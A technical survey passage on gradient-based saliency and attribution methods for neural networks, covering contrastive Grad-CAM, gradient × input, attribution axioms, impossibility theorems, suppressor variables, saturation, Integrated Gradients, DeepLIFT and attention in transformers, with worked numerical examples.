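A class-contrastive gradient compares the target class with its alternatives. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) framed the task as answering "Why P, rather than Q?" and used Grad-CAM to display the answer. Wang and Wang compare three ways to subtract the gradients of the other classes. For class 1 in the example, they give:

| Gradient | What it subtracts | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
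|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | nothing | 2 | 1 |
| Mean contrast | plain average of the other classes | 1 | 1 |
| Max contrast | the strongest rival | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted contrast | average weighted by the rivals' probabilities | about 0.095 | 1 |

The weighted contrast equals the gradient of log p(c), divided by 1 − p(c), so it needs only one backward pass and, once scaled, gives the same map as the probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the equivalent result for Grad-CAM. Wang and Wang found that the mean contrast hardly differs from the logit gradient when there are many classes, as did Eriksson and colleagues. This is because most classes have little to do with the image.

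In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a network mistook a black-footed albatross for a northern fulmar and gave "albatross" a probability of 0.221. The Grad-CAM maps made from logits highlighted the bird for both species. Blurring the areas that counted against "albatross" should have raised its probability. The probability fell below 0.05 when those areas were taken from the logit map, but rose to 0.835 when they were taken from the weighted contrast.

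They repeated this kind of test on a data set of 200 bird species, using images where the runner-up class had a probability above 0.1. The runner-up's share of the top two classes' combined probability averaged 0.290 at the start. Keeping only the areas marked as favouring the runner-up raised this share to 0.406 with logit-based Grad-CAM and to 0.776 with the weighted contrast. Eriksson and colleagues got 0.461 and 0.759 from a starting share of 0.288, but they could not reproduce the look of the published heat maps.

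*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tests whether a saliency method distinguishes a network's top two classes. It makes a map for each class and measures how much the brightest 5% of pixels in the two maps overlap. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50%. Most of the five methods tested, all relatives of Grad-CAM, failed.

Their own method averages the gradients of the classes that the network most often confuses with the target, then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as this average. This can remove too much. If the target's gradient is (4, 1) and the average is (2, 0), the result is (0, 1), even though feature 1 raises the target's score twice as fast as it raises the rivals' average score. Subtracting the average would leave (2, 1).

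Taking absolute values also discards information from contrastive gradients. For class 2 in the example, the log-probability gradient is about (0.03, −0.72), because feature 2 counts against that class. Without the signs, the maps for classes 1 and 2 both highlight feature 2. In a two-class network, a rise in one probability is an equal fall in the other, so the signed probability gradients are exact opposites and their gradient-norm maps are identical. The two maps would overlap completely in the test by Williamson and colleagues. Comparisons of two classes that use probability gradients should therefore keep the signs.

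## What a large gradient does and does not show

People who see a bright pixel on a gradient-norm map tend to reason in four steps:

1. The gradient is large at this pixel.
2. So a small change to the pixel would move the score.
3. So the pixel matters to this prediction.
4. So the pixel is evidence for the class, in the world as well as in the model.

The second step follows from the definition of a derivative if the change is small enough for the linear approximation to hold. Whether the third step follows depends on what "matters" means. The fourth step can fail even when the model makes no mistakes.

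### Sensitivity and contribution

Suppose a model computes f = 10a + b, and the input is a = 0.1 and b = 50. The score is 51 and the gradient is (10, 1), so the map ranks a first. This ranking is correct for small changes, since raising a by 0.01 adds 0.1 to the score, while raising b by 0.01 adds only 0.01. But b contributes almost all of the score. Setting a to zero lowers the score only to 50, while setting b to zero lowers it to 1.

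The gradient measures sensitivity to very small changes. The second comparison measures contribution, which is how much of the output results from an element having its present value instead of a reference value. Sensitivities are useful for raising the score with the smallest possible change, but explaining why the score is 51 requires contributions. A gradient-norm map does not contain contributions because they depend on a reference input, and the derivative at a single point does not use one.

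### Gradient × input

The simplest way to turn sensitivities into contributions is to multiply each derivative by its input value. In the example this gives 1 for a and 50 for b, which add up to the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that people who work with linear models routinely inspect the products of coefficients and feature values, and call gradient × input a reasonable starting point for deep networks. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, credit the method to Shrikumar and colleagues, who wanted sharper maps of images. Some of that sharpness probably comes from the photograph, because multiplying by the pixel values copies its edges into the map.

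The products add up to the score exactly when a network's layers use ReLUs and have no bias terms, the constants that a layer normally adds to its weighted sums. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. The small two-unit network used earlier is one example. At the input (3, 1), its gradient is (8, −7), so the products are 24 and −7, and their sum is 17, which is the logit. Hesse and colleagues prove that, for such networks, gradient × input equals Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference. They made such networks by removing the bias terms from ordinary ones, and found that this reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the two areas they tried.

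For other functions, the products of input and gradient may not add up to the score. For the score x₁² + x₁x₂ at (1, 2), the products are 4 and 2, which sum to 6, but the score is 3. Doubling the input quadruples this score, and Hesse and colleagues show that for functions that scale this way, Integrated Gradients gives half of each product, here 2 and 1. In an ordinary network with bias terms, doubling the input need not double or quadruple the score, so the products need not add up to anything meaningful.

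Gradient × input also depends on where an input's zero is set. If we record b in the first example as its deviation from 50, the formula becomes 10a + b + 50 and the value of b becomes 0. The predictions and the gradient stay the same, but the product for b falls from 50 to 0. Changing an input's units, by contrast, changes the gradient but not the product.

When a photograph's pixel values run from 0 to 1, zero means black, so a black pixel gets no credit even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour. If the program first subtracts the average brightness, as many do, pixels of average brightness get no credit instead.

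### Which axioms the gradient meets

Sundararajan and colleagues listed axioms, or properties that any attribution method ought to have. They preferred axioms to experiments because every experimental test they could think of mixed up three possible problems: unnatural images produced by altering pixels, faults in the model, and faults in the explanation method. The table gives the main axioms, with Hesse and colleagues' verdicts on the signed gradient. The last column follows from the definition of the gradient-norm map.

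| Axiom | Requirement | Signed gradient | Gradient-norm map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same map | meets | meets |
| Dummy | An input that never affects the output gets zero | meets | meets |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal scores | meets | meets |
| Linearity | The map of a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their maps | meets | fails |
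| Completeness | The scores add up to the output minus the output at the reference input | fails | fails |

Implementation invariance holds because the chain rule gives the same derivative however a program splits the function into layers. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass modified quantities backwards instead of derivatives, lack this property. The guarantee applies to the output being differentiated, so two networks with identical probabilities but different logits can still have different logit maps, by the logit-shift argument.

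Gradient-norm maps satisfy the dummy axiom, so they never highlight an input that the network ignores everywhere. But an input that decides the outcome can also have a gradient of zero, because of saturation.

The map violates linearity only because it discards signs. If one network has a derivative of 3 for a pixel and another has −3, a model that averages their outputs has a derivative of 0. Its map is therefore 0 at that pixel, while the average of the two networks' maps is 3.

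Completeness requires contribution scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for a reference. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, explain that this gives the size and sign of each score a meaning, as the amount by which an input feature raised or lowered the output relative to the reference. A gradient measures sensitivity, the rate at which the output changes per unit of input. Its entries need not add up to a difference between two outputs, so failing completeness is not a defect in a gradient.

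The axioms also don't settle which method is best. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claim that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy the 2017 axioms. They prove uniqueness from different sets of axioms, but those proofs support the method only for users who accept the axioms.

### The impossibility theorems

Completeness has a drawback, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) shows. The paper studies questions about how a model behaves near one input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output responds to the feature at all. Its main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which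 averages a feature's effect over many combinations of present and absent features. Linearity here is a mild condition. If a model has no interactions between features, each feature's score must depend only on that feature's part of the model.

The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The reference input, or some of the reference inputs if there are several, must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. A black image is usually far from the photograph, so it qualifies.
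- The class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and bend freely further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size qualify.

Under these assumptions, a user who sees only the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing when deciding which of two local behaviours a model has. For any decision rule, the worst-case rate of correct answers for models with the first behaviour and the worst-case rate for models with the second add up to at most one, the total a coin flip achieves.

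Three models with one feature, t, are enough to see why. The reference value is 0 and the input is 2:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Complete attribution | Gradient at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3t up to t = 1, then 4 − t | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 2t up to t = 1, then 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the two outputs, which is 2 in every row. But near the input, the first model's output rises, the second's falls and the third's is flat. The signed gradient distinguishes all three. A gradient-norm map shows 1, 1 and 0, so it identifies the flat model but doesn't show whether raising t would increase or decrease the output of the other two.

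Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient can be used to determine without error whether the output responds noticeably to a sufficiently small change in a feature. How small the change must be depends on the model. The score Ct² has zero gradient at t = 0 for every C, but for any fixed size of change, a large enough C makes the score move a lot. The gradient therefore cannot detect differences between models that appear only away from the input. Complete and linear methods can fail however small the neighbourhood is, even when the two models being compared have different slopes at the input.

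A worst-case theorem can depend on models that nobody would train, and Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection in two ways. They first consider a family of very simple models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the reference, a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope for between a quarter and half of these models.

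They then trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples from each set, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. The first task was to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it. The second was to predict, from the size of the attribution, whether changing the feature would make the output vary more than changing 80% of the features would. This second task is close to how people read a gradient-norm map.

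SHAP and Integrated Gradients were near chance in almost every case. On some tabular datasets, the gradient did much better than chance, as did SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs around the input. On images, every method was close to chance.

The image result counts against step 2 as people use it in practice, since they rarely have infinitesimal changes in mind. It is also somewhat surprising, because the results were similar for changes of only 1% of the range, where a derivative ought to predict well. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tables were simpler, and so closer to linear. The tiny effects of single pixels may also have contributed. With changes below 1%, the output sometimes did not move within the computer's numerical precision, so some comparisons may have been between effects too small to rank. The experiment provides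 little evidence about groups of neighbouring pixels, which are what most people look at.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about a specific change by making the change and running the model. They give a formula for how many random trials this takes. Suppose a 1% change in the output counts as a response, the feature may change by 5%, and the output can never change faster than the input. For one feature, the formula gives a better than 90% chance of detecting a response with five trials. For ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 trials. Direct testing is therefore practical for a few features or for checking a specific suspicion, but not for a whole photograph without further assumptions about the model. A gradient map can help in choosing what to test.

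Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, although this makes it less reliable for local questions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a separate impossibility result, in which one score per feature cannot represent even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

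### Suppressor variables

Step 4 is an inference from the model to the world. It fails when the model has learned something false, but it can also fail when the model is as good as possible.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple case. One channel of a brain recording contains the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat. A second channel contains only the disturbance:

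x₁ = signal + disturbance

x₂ = disturbance

Suppose the signal is 1 when a person is doing a task and −1 otherwise. If the disturbance is 5 and the person is doing the task, the first channel reads 6 (signal plus disturbance) and the second reads 5 (disturbance only). The first channel alone is hard to interpret because the disturbance is much larger than the signal, but the difference x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. The best model therefore has the gradient (1, −1), and its gradient-norm map gives both channels the same value, even though the second channel alone carries no information about the task.

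A variable like x₂ is called a suppressor. It has no statistical relation to the label, but the model predicts better with it because it helps remove noise from another variable.

Steps 2 and 3 hold here. If x₂ rises by 1 and x₁ is unchanged, the score falls by 1, so the model depends on x₂. But the heartbeat never changes x₂ alone. When the disturbance rises by 1, both channels rise by 1 and the score stays the same.

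The sign of the gradient doesn't reveal a suppressor, although the minus sign in this example might suggest otherwise. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues simulate two channels with correlated noise. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the second only 0.04. The best linear classifier weights the channels in the proportion 1 to 2, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. Both weights are positive, and the uninformative channel has the larger one. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

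### How other explanation methods handle suppressors

This problem affects many methods besides the gradient. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a range of methods give for the best classifier in a two-variable problem of this kind. The weight of the suppressor, relative to that of the informative variable, is

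−c × s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two variables, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. Without correlation, the suppressor gets no weight. With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is about −1.01, so a gradient-norm map shows the two variables as almost equally important.

Integrated Gradients, LIME and the usual form of SHAP also assign importance to the suppressor, and so does a common test that removes features to see whether predictions get worse. Keeping only the top-ranked features would not solve this, because the suppressor can rank first. The methods that gave it exactly zero importance all used the statistics of the training data. One of them, the activation pattern that Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2013, replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the heartbeat example,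 the output equals the signal, which varies with x₁ but not with x₂, so the pattern correctly singles out the first channel.

A method that uses only the model cannot determine whether a feature with a large gradient is related to the label. The model x₁ − x₂ has the same gradient whatever data it was trained on. The weight on x₂ removes noise if x₂ is pure disturbance, but it adds evidence if x₁ and x₂ are independent measurements that both relate to the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument against interpreting any model, however simple, without knowledge of its data. None of the axioms above involves the data or the label, so a method can satisfy all of them and still assign importance to a suppressor.

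Their examples suggest where this could matter. A disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model would adjust for age, and a map would highlight age. A hiring model may have a large gradient for a protected attribute such as sex because it exploits that attribute or because it removes the attribute's influence from another input. An auditor who sees only the map cannot tell these cases apart, although one may be discrimination and the other a correction for it. In photographs, lighting, weather or an object in front of the subject could be suppressors. There is less evidence for photographs than for the linear cases, because nobody knows in advance which parts of a real photograph are suppressors.

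### Should an explanation leave suppressors out?

In the 2024 paper, Haufe and colleagues count it as a failure when a method highlights a suppressor. Their requirement, called the statistical association property, is that any feature a method marks as important must be statistically related to the label. They argue that debugging a model, making scientific discoveries and choosing where to intervene all depend on this property.

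That requirement suits some purposes better than others. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on the model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the label. In the first sense, a map that highlights x₂ is faithful. An engineer who wants to know which sensor the system needs should see x₂ on the map, because the predictions would get much worse if that sensor broke. A neuroscientist looking for the source of the signal should not see x₂ there, and would be mistaken to treat the map, which describes the model, as a description of the brain.

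Checking each feature separately against the label misses features that matter only in combination. Suppose a lamp is on only when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together determine it. A method that required each feature to be associated with the label on its own would give both switches zero importance. *cc-Shapley* (2026) raises this problem. Measuring importance in the presence of other features finds such combinations, but it also assigns importance to suppressors, which measuring one feature at a time avoids.

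The paper explains suppression as collider bias, in which fixing a common effect links two otherwise independent causes. In the heartbeat example, the signal and the disturbance are independent, but both affect x₁. Once x₁ is known to be 6, a disturbance of 5 implies a signal of 1. The paper concludes that measuring the importance of several features at once requires knowing the causal relations among them. A gradient-norm map does not show these relations, so step 4 always needs evidence from outside the map.

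## Saturation: important features with gradients near zero

A gradient can be zero for a feature that decides the outcome. Baehrens and colleagues described such a case when they introduced explanation vectors. Their example has three clusters of points side by side, with the middle cluster in a different class from the outer two, so only the horizontal position matters. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so the slope there is zero in every direction and the explanation vector is zero too.

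Their remedy uses the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the direction in which a small step away from the centre lowers the probability of the class most. Suppose the probability of the middle class is exp(−x₁²), where x₁ is the horizontal distance from the centre. At the centre, the probability of not belonging to the class then has a second derivative of 2 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to the vertical position. The eigenvector therefore points along x₁, and moving by 0.5 to either side lowers the probability of the class from 1 to about 0.78. The Hessian does not show whether to move left or right, but a gradient-norm map would discard the sign anyway.

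Baehrens and colleagues admit that the Hessian doesn't help where the probability is flat, because the second derivatives are zero there too. A Parzen window estimator with a wider window can still detect the coarse structure, but only if the point is close enough to the border between classes. The Hessian also helps little with the logits of many image networks. A network of weighted sums and ReLUs is linear wherever no unit switches on or off, so the second derivatives of its logits are zero almost everywhere.

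### Is a gradient of zero wrong?

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of one variable:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is also 0. But moving x from a reference value of 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1, and x is the only feature that could have caused this change.

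They turn the example into an axiom, Sensitivity(a). If an input and its reference differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. The gradient violates this axiom. Integrated Gradients satisfies it by collecting gradients along the whole path from the reference to the input:

score of feature i = (value of i − reference value of i) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight path

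In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

A program approximates the average by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points. With five points, at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the derivative is 1 only at the first two, so the score is 0.8. Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number at 20 to 300. The scores should add up to the change in output, so a user can detect a poor approximation by comparing their sum with that change.

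The gradient of 0 at x = 2 is still a correct answer to the question of what a very small change would do. It becomes wrong only when someone reads it as a contribution. The distinction is harder to draw with two features, as in this example from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*:

F(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

At a = 1 and b = 1, the sum is 2, the output is 1, and both derivatives are zero. Setting either feature to zero leaves the output at 1 because the other is enough on its own. The output falls to 0 only when both are set to zero. So a gradient map and a test that removes one feature at a time both give each feature an importance of zero. With a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5.

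In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) use Judea Pearl's firing squad analogy to explain this kind of redundancy. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would kill him. The prisoner still dies if one soldier is stopped, so testing each soldier separately makes both look innocent.

Whether zero is the wrong score for a therefore depends on what the score is used for. Suppose a and b are two smoke detectors connected to one alarm. A technician who wants to know whether the alarm would keep ringing without detector a can rely on the zero, as long as detector b stays. An investigator who wants to know why the alarm rang cannot rely on it, because both detectors score zero, which would mean that neither caused the alarm.

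Integrated Gradients can also give zero to a feature that matters. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a reference of (0, 0), x₁ is the smaller value along the whole path, so it gets the full score of 1. x₂ gets 0, although setting it to zero would lower the output to 0. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which features can change from their reference values, gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

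### Three meanings of saturation

Researchers use the word "saturation" for three different things, which affect a map in different ways:

- **A flat unit.** A ReLU with a negative input passes no gradient back, and a sigmoid unit, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, passes back very little when its input is large. This weakens only the routes through that unit, so one feature can disappear from the map while others remain. It can change the ranking of features.
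- **A confident softmax.** In a two-class model, the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and about 0.0025 at a logit of 6. It is the same for every pixel.
- **An output that stops rising along a path.** As an image changes gradually from the reference to its actual form, the score for its class may reach its final level early and then stay there.

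The softmax factor affects comparisons between images but not the ranking of pixels within one image. If two images have the same logit gradient, but one has a logit of 6 and the other a logit of 0, the first has a probability map about 100 times weaker. An average over many images would therefore mostly reflect the uncertain ones. With more than two classes, the same factor multiplies the weighted contrast between the target and its rivals. Differentiating the logit instead of the probability avoids this factor, but not the other two kinds of saturation.

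The output can be flat along a path even when individual derivatives are large. The slope along the path is the sum, over all features, of each derivative multiplied by that feature's difference from the reference. Suppose two features both differ from their reference values by 1 and have derivatives of 5 and −5. Their contributions cancel, so the slope is zero, but a gradient-norm map shows both features as bright. In a network with many thousands of inputs, saturation can therefore produce a map full of large values instead of a dark one.

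### Measurements on image networks

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image network. They took 30 random ImageNet photographs and raised the brightness of each in steps from black to its actual level. The probability of the top class flattened out for every image, usually at about 20% of full brightness. It flattened even when it ended well below 1. The logits and the outputs of the intermediate layers flattened too, so the softmax could not be the only cause.

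A well-trained network can have gradients near zero for important features, even though saturated units are known to slow down training. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that these gradients are not small early in training and shrink only after the network has learned the features well, when the input lies far from the decision boundary. They do not test this hypothesis.

The network labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the bright pixels on the gradient map lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out these areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. They concluded that the areas were irrelevant and that the gradient had not measured importance.

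The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker than it looks, because removing a feature can leave the output unchanged when another feature takes its place, as in min(1, a + b). The second conclusion holds for contributions, since the network did not need those areas. Because the probability was so close to 1, all the derivatives were also small, and scaling the map for display would have made the largest ones look important.

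Miglani and colleagues examined more images and measured how much of an Integrated Gradients map comes from the flat part of the path. For each image, they found the point where the logit had completed 90% of its change, then computed Integrated Gradients separately for the parts of the path before and after it. The two results add up to the full map. They used 2,500 images from the ImageNet validation set, three networks, 200 steps and a reference of zero, which appears as uniform grey because of the way the networks normalise their inputs. The table gives their averages:

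| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the path needed for 90% of the change | 28% | 38% | 49% |
| Norm of the later part divided by that of the earlier part | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Cosine similarity of the two parts | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity of the earlier part to the full map | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity of the later part to the full map | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
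| Perturbation measure, earlier part | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Perturbation measure, later part | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| Perturbation measure, full map | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |

Cosine similarity is 1 for two proportional maps and 0 for two that have nothing in common. For the perturbation measure, Miglani and colleagues deleted pixels in steps of 10% of the image, once starting with the highest-ranked pixels and once with the lowest, and took the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means the ranking separates important pixels from unimportant ones more clearly.

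On Inception-v3, the part of the path with 10% of the change has about 2.5 times the norm of the part with 90%. This is possible because of cancellation. Suppose there are only two pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier part | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6.7 |
| Later part | 12 | −11 | 1 | 16.3 |
| Full map | 18 | −8 | 10 | 19.7 |

The earlier part accounts for 9 of the 10 units of increase in the output, but the later part has a norm about 2.4 times as large. The scores in the full map add up correctly, but pixel 2 appears to count against the class even though it counted in favour during most of the increase.

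### The gradient at the endpoint

A gradient-norm map uses only the gradient at the end of the path, which for a typical image lies well inside the flat part. Miglani and colleagues' results suggest that gradients there are a poor measure of pixels' contributions. The later part of the path gave noisier maps and ranked pixels less faithfully on all three networks. Its maps also changed more when they added a little noise to the image.

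This evidence is indirect, however, because the tests used an average over many gradients, multiplied by the differences from the reference, rather than the single gradient at the end. There is little reason to expect a single gradient to do better, since it lacks the benefit of averaging. The perturbation measure also replaces pixels with their reference values, so it tests contribution relative to that reference. A map that correctly showed the effect of very small changes could still get a low score.

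### Is Integrated Gradients a cure?

Integrated Gradients fully solves the one-variable example but only partly solves the problem on real networks. There, its maps look more like maps computed from the later, saturated part of the path than like those from the earlier part, where the output is still rising. Someone who chooses the method to avoid saturated gradients therefore gets a map made mostly from them. On the perturbation measure, however, the full map scores much closer to the map from the earlier part. The gradients from the earlier part evidently improve the ranking even though they make up the smaller share of the full map.

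Miglani and colleagues propose stopping at the 90% point, which gave the best scores on all three networks. It is unclear whether this is the right correction. A photograph 28% of the way from grey has only 28% of its normal contrast, and the network may recognise it by different features from those it uses at full contrast. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that as their images became brighter, the important pixels moved from the camera itself to the region above it. They speculate that the network first responds to strong, distinctive patterns and then adjusts its prediction using weaker ones. If so, stopping early leaves out small but real contributions.

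Miglani and colleagues more cautiously advise plotting the output and the gradient's size along the path before trusting the map. They also warn that using the probability instead of the logit does not generally solve the problem. The softmax can weaken the gradients in the flat part when the probability is close to 1, but it can strengthen them when the probability levels off at a lower value.

Other methods replace the straight line between the reference and the input with a path that depends on the model. Guided IG chooses its path according to the sizes of the gradients, to avoid flat regions. *IG2* (2024) changes both the path and the reference, and *EAP-GP* (2025) uses such a path to address saturation in searches for the internal components behind a model's behaviour. Users of these methods have to justify the choice of path as well.

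Designing the network differently can also prevent this kind of saturation. In the networks without bias terms that Hesse and colleagues built, halving the input halves the logit. If the reference is zero, the logit therefore rises in a straight line along the whole path and cannot level off. The gradient is the same at every point on the path, which is why gradient × input equals Integrated Gradients for these networks. Redundant features can still get a gradient of zero. For example, max(a, b) needs no bias term, but its gradient at (3, 2) is (1, 0), even though b would keep the output at 2 if a were missing.

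Integrated Gradients also gives zero in a case described in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), where a ReLU outputs zero at the reference, at the input and everywhere on the path between them. Every gradient on the path is zero, so every score is zero, although a slightly different input would raise the output. The scores are correct as a statement about contributions, because the output did not change and there is nothing to divide among the features. The paper counts this result as a failure, but it is one only if the user wants to know what could change the output.

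### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a reference, and records how much each unit's value differs between the two. In the backward pass, it replaces each unit's derivative with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. An earlier version of the work, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), warned that gradient maps mislead where the local gradient is zero.

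The method handles min(1, a + b) as follows, if the network computes it as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) and the reference is (0, 0):

1. The input of the ReLU is 1 at the reference and −1 at (1, 1), a change of −2.
2. The output of the ReLU is 1 at the reference and 0 at (1, 1), a change of −1.
3. The ratio of the two changes is 0.5, while the derivative at (1, 1) is 0.
4. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so each feature has a multiplier of 0.5. Both features changed by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5.

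This agrees with Integrated Gradients but takes only one backward pass. For min(x₁, x₂), this basic rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, as Integrated Gradients does. To handle such cases, Shrikumar and colleagues added the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately.

As with Integrated Gradients, the scores depend on the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues used a black image for handwritten digits, because the background is black. For DNA sequences, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence. A reference is necessary only for questions about contribution, and plain gradients avoid having to choose one, though Shrikumar and colleagues see its absence as a limitation.

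### Integrated Decision Gradients

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) keeps the straight path but multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output at that point. This gives little weight to gradients from flat sections of the path and more to those from steep ones. The method also places more of its sampling points where the output changes fastest. In one example, it put 31 of 50 points in the first 20% of the path, where the logit rose from 0 to 7.2.

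Walker and colleagues report better results than Integrated Gradients, the truncated version by Miglani and colleagues, and two methods with other paths. They used three ImageNet networks and tests that delete or restore pixels in order of importance. They also state that their method satisfies the same axioms as Integrated Gradients, including completeness, under the same assumptions. Their formula does not support this. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with x = 2 and a reference of 0, the slope along the first half of the path is 2, so the method gives a score of 2 for an output change of 1. (They also give the Integrated Gradients score for this function as 2, but it is 1.)

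Rescaling the scores would restore the total. However, where the output falls along the path, the negative slope reverses the sign of every gradient, so a feature that pulls the score down there gets positive credit. The method is better suited to ranking pixels than to dividing up a score.

### Saturation in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have another source of small gradients. Their attention layers let each position in a text collect information from other positions. An attention layer scores each position by comparing a query vector with that position's key vector. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of value vectors.

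The attention softmax is nearly flat when one weight is close to 1. Suppose a position has a weight of 0.9975 and replacing its key would lower its score by 8. Its weight would fall to about 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the derivative of the weight with respect to the score is about 0.0025 at the present score, so multiplying it by the change of 8 gives an estimated drop of only 0.02.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found errors of this kind in the language model Pythia-12B. They used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal component's value with its value for a different prompt. The estimates missed many keys and queries with large effects, often ones whose replacement would have changed the attention weights considerably. They greatly reduced the number of misses by recomputing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing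 this for all keys and queries together takes less computation than two forward passes.

Edin and colleagues describe a different cause, which they call attention self-repair. In their example, three positions have attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing the score of one of the first two positions shifts its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing both shifts the weight to the third position and lowers the output to 0. The derivative of the output with respect to each score is zero, although its derivative with respect to each of the first two weights is 1.

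*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) cites a claim from other work that the attention softmax saturates easily and that this is a major reason gradient-based explanations fail in language models. In the example by Edin and colleagues, however, the gradient vanishes because the two positions are redundant, as a and b are in min(1, a + b). The softmax is not saturated there, since it responds most strongly at a weight of 0.5.

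Edin and colleagues searched the top 1% of attention weights by importance and found this redundancy in every input, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and the data set. To correct for it, they recompute the softmax during the backward pass with a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more equal. The result approximates the effect of changing several scores at once. They acknowledge that this is right only if the change would affect those scores together.

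The full method, GIM, adds two other corrections. It treats the scale factor in normalisation layers as a constant, and it halves the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, GIM scored 0.69 for Llama-3.2 1B on a test that removes the highest-ranked parts of the text. It scored 0.68 without the temperature change, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.36 without the normalisation correction. Correcting for self-repair therefore contributed little to this result, although self-repair may be widespread.

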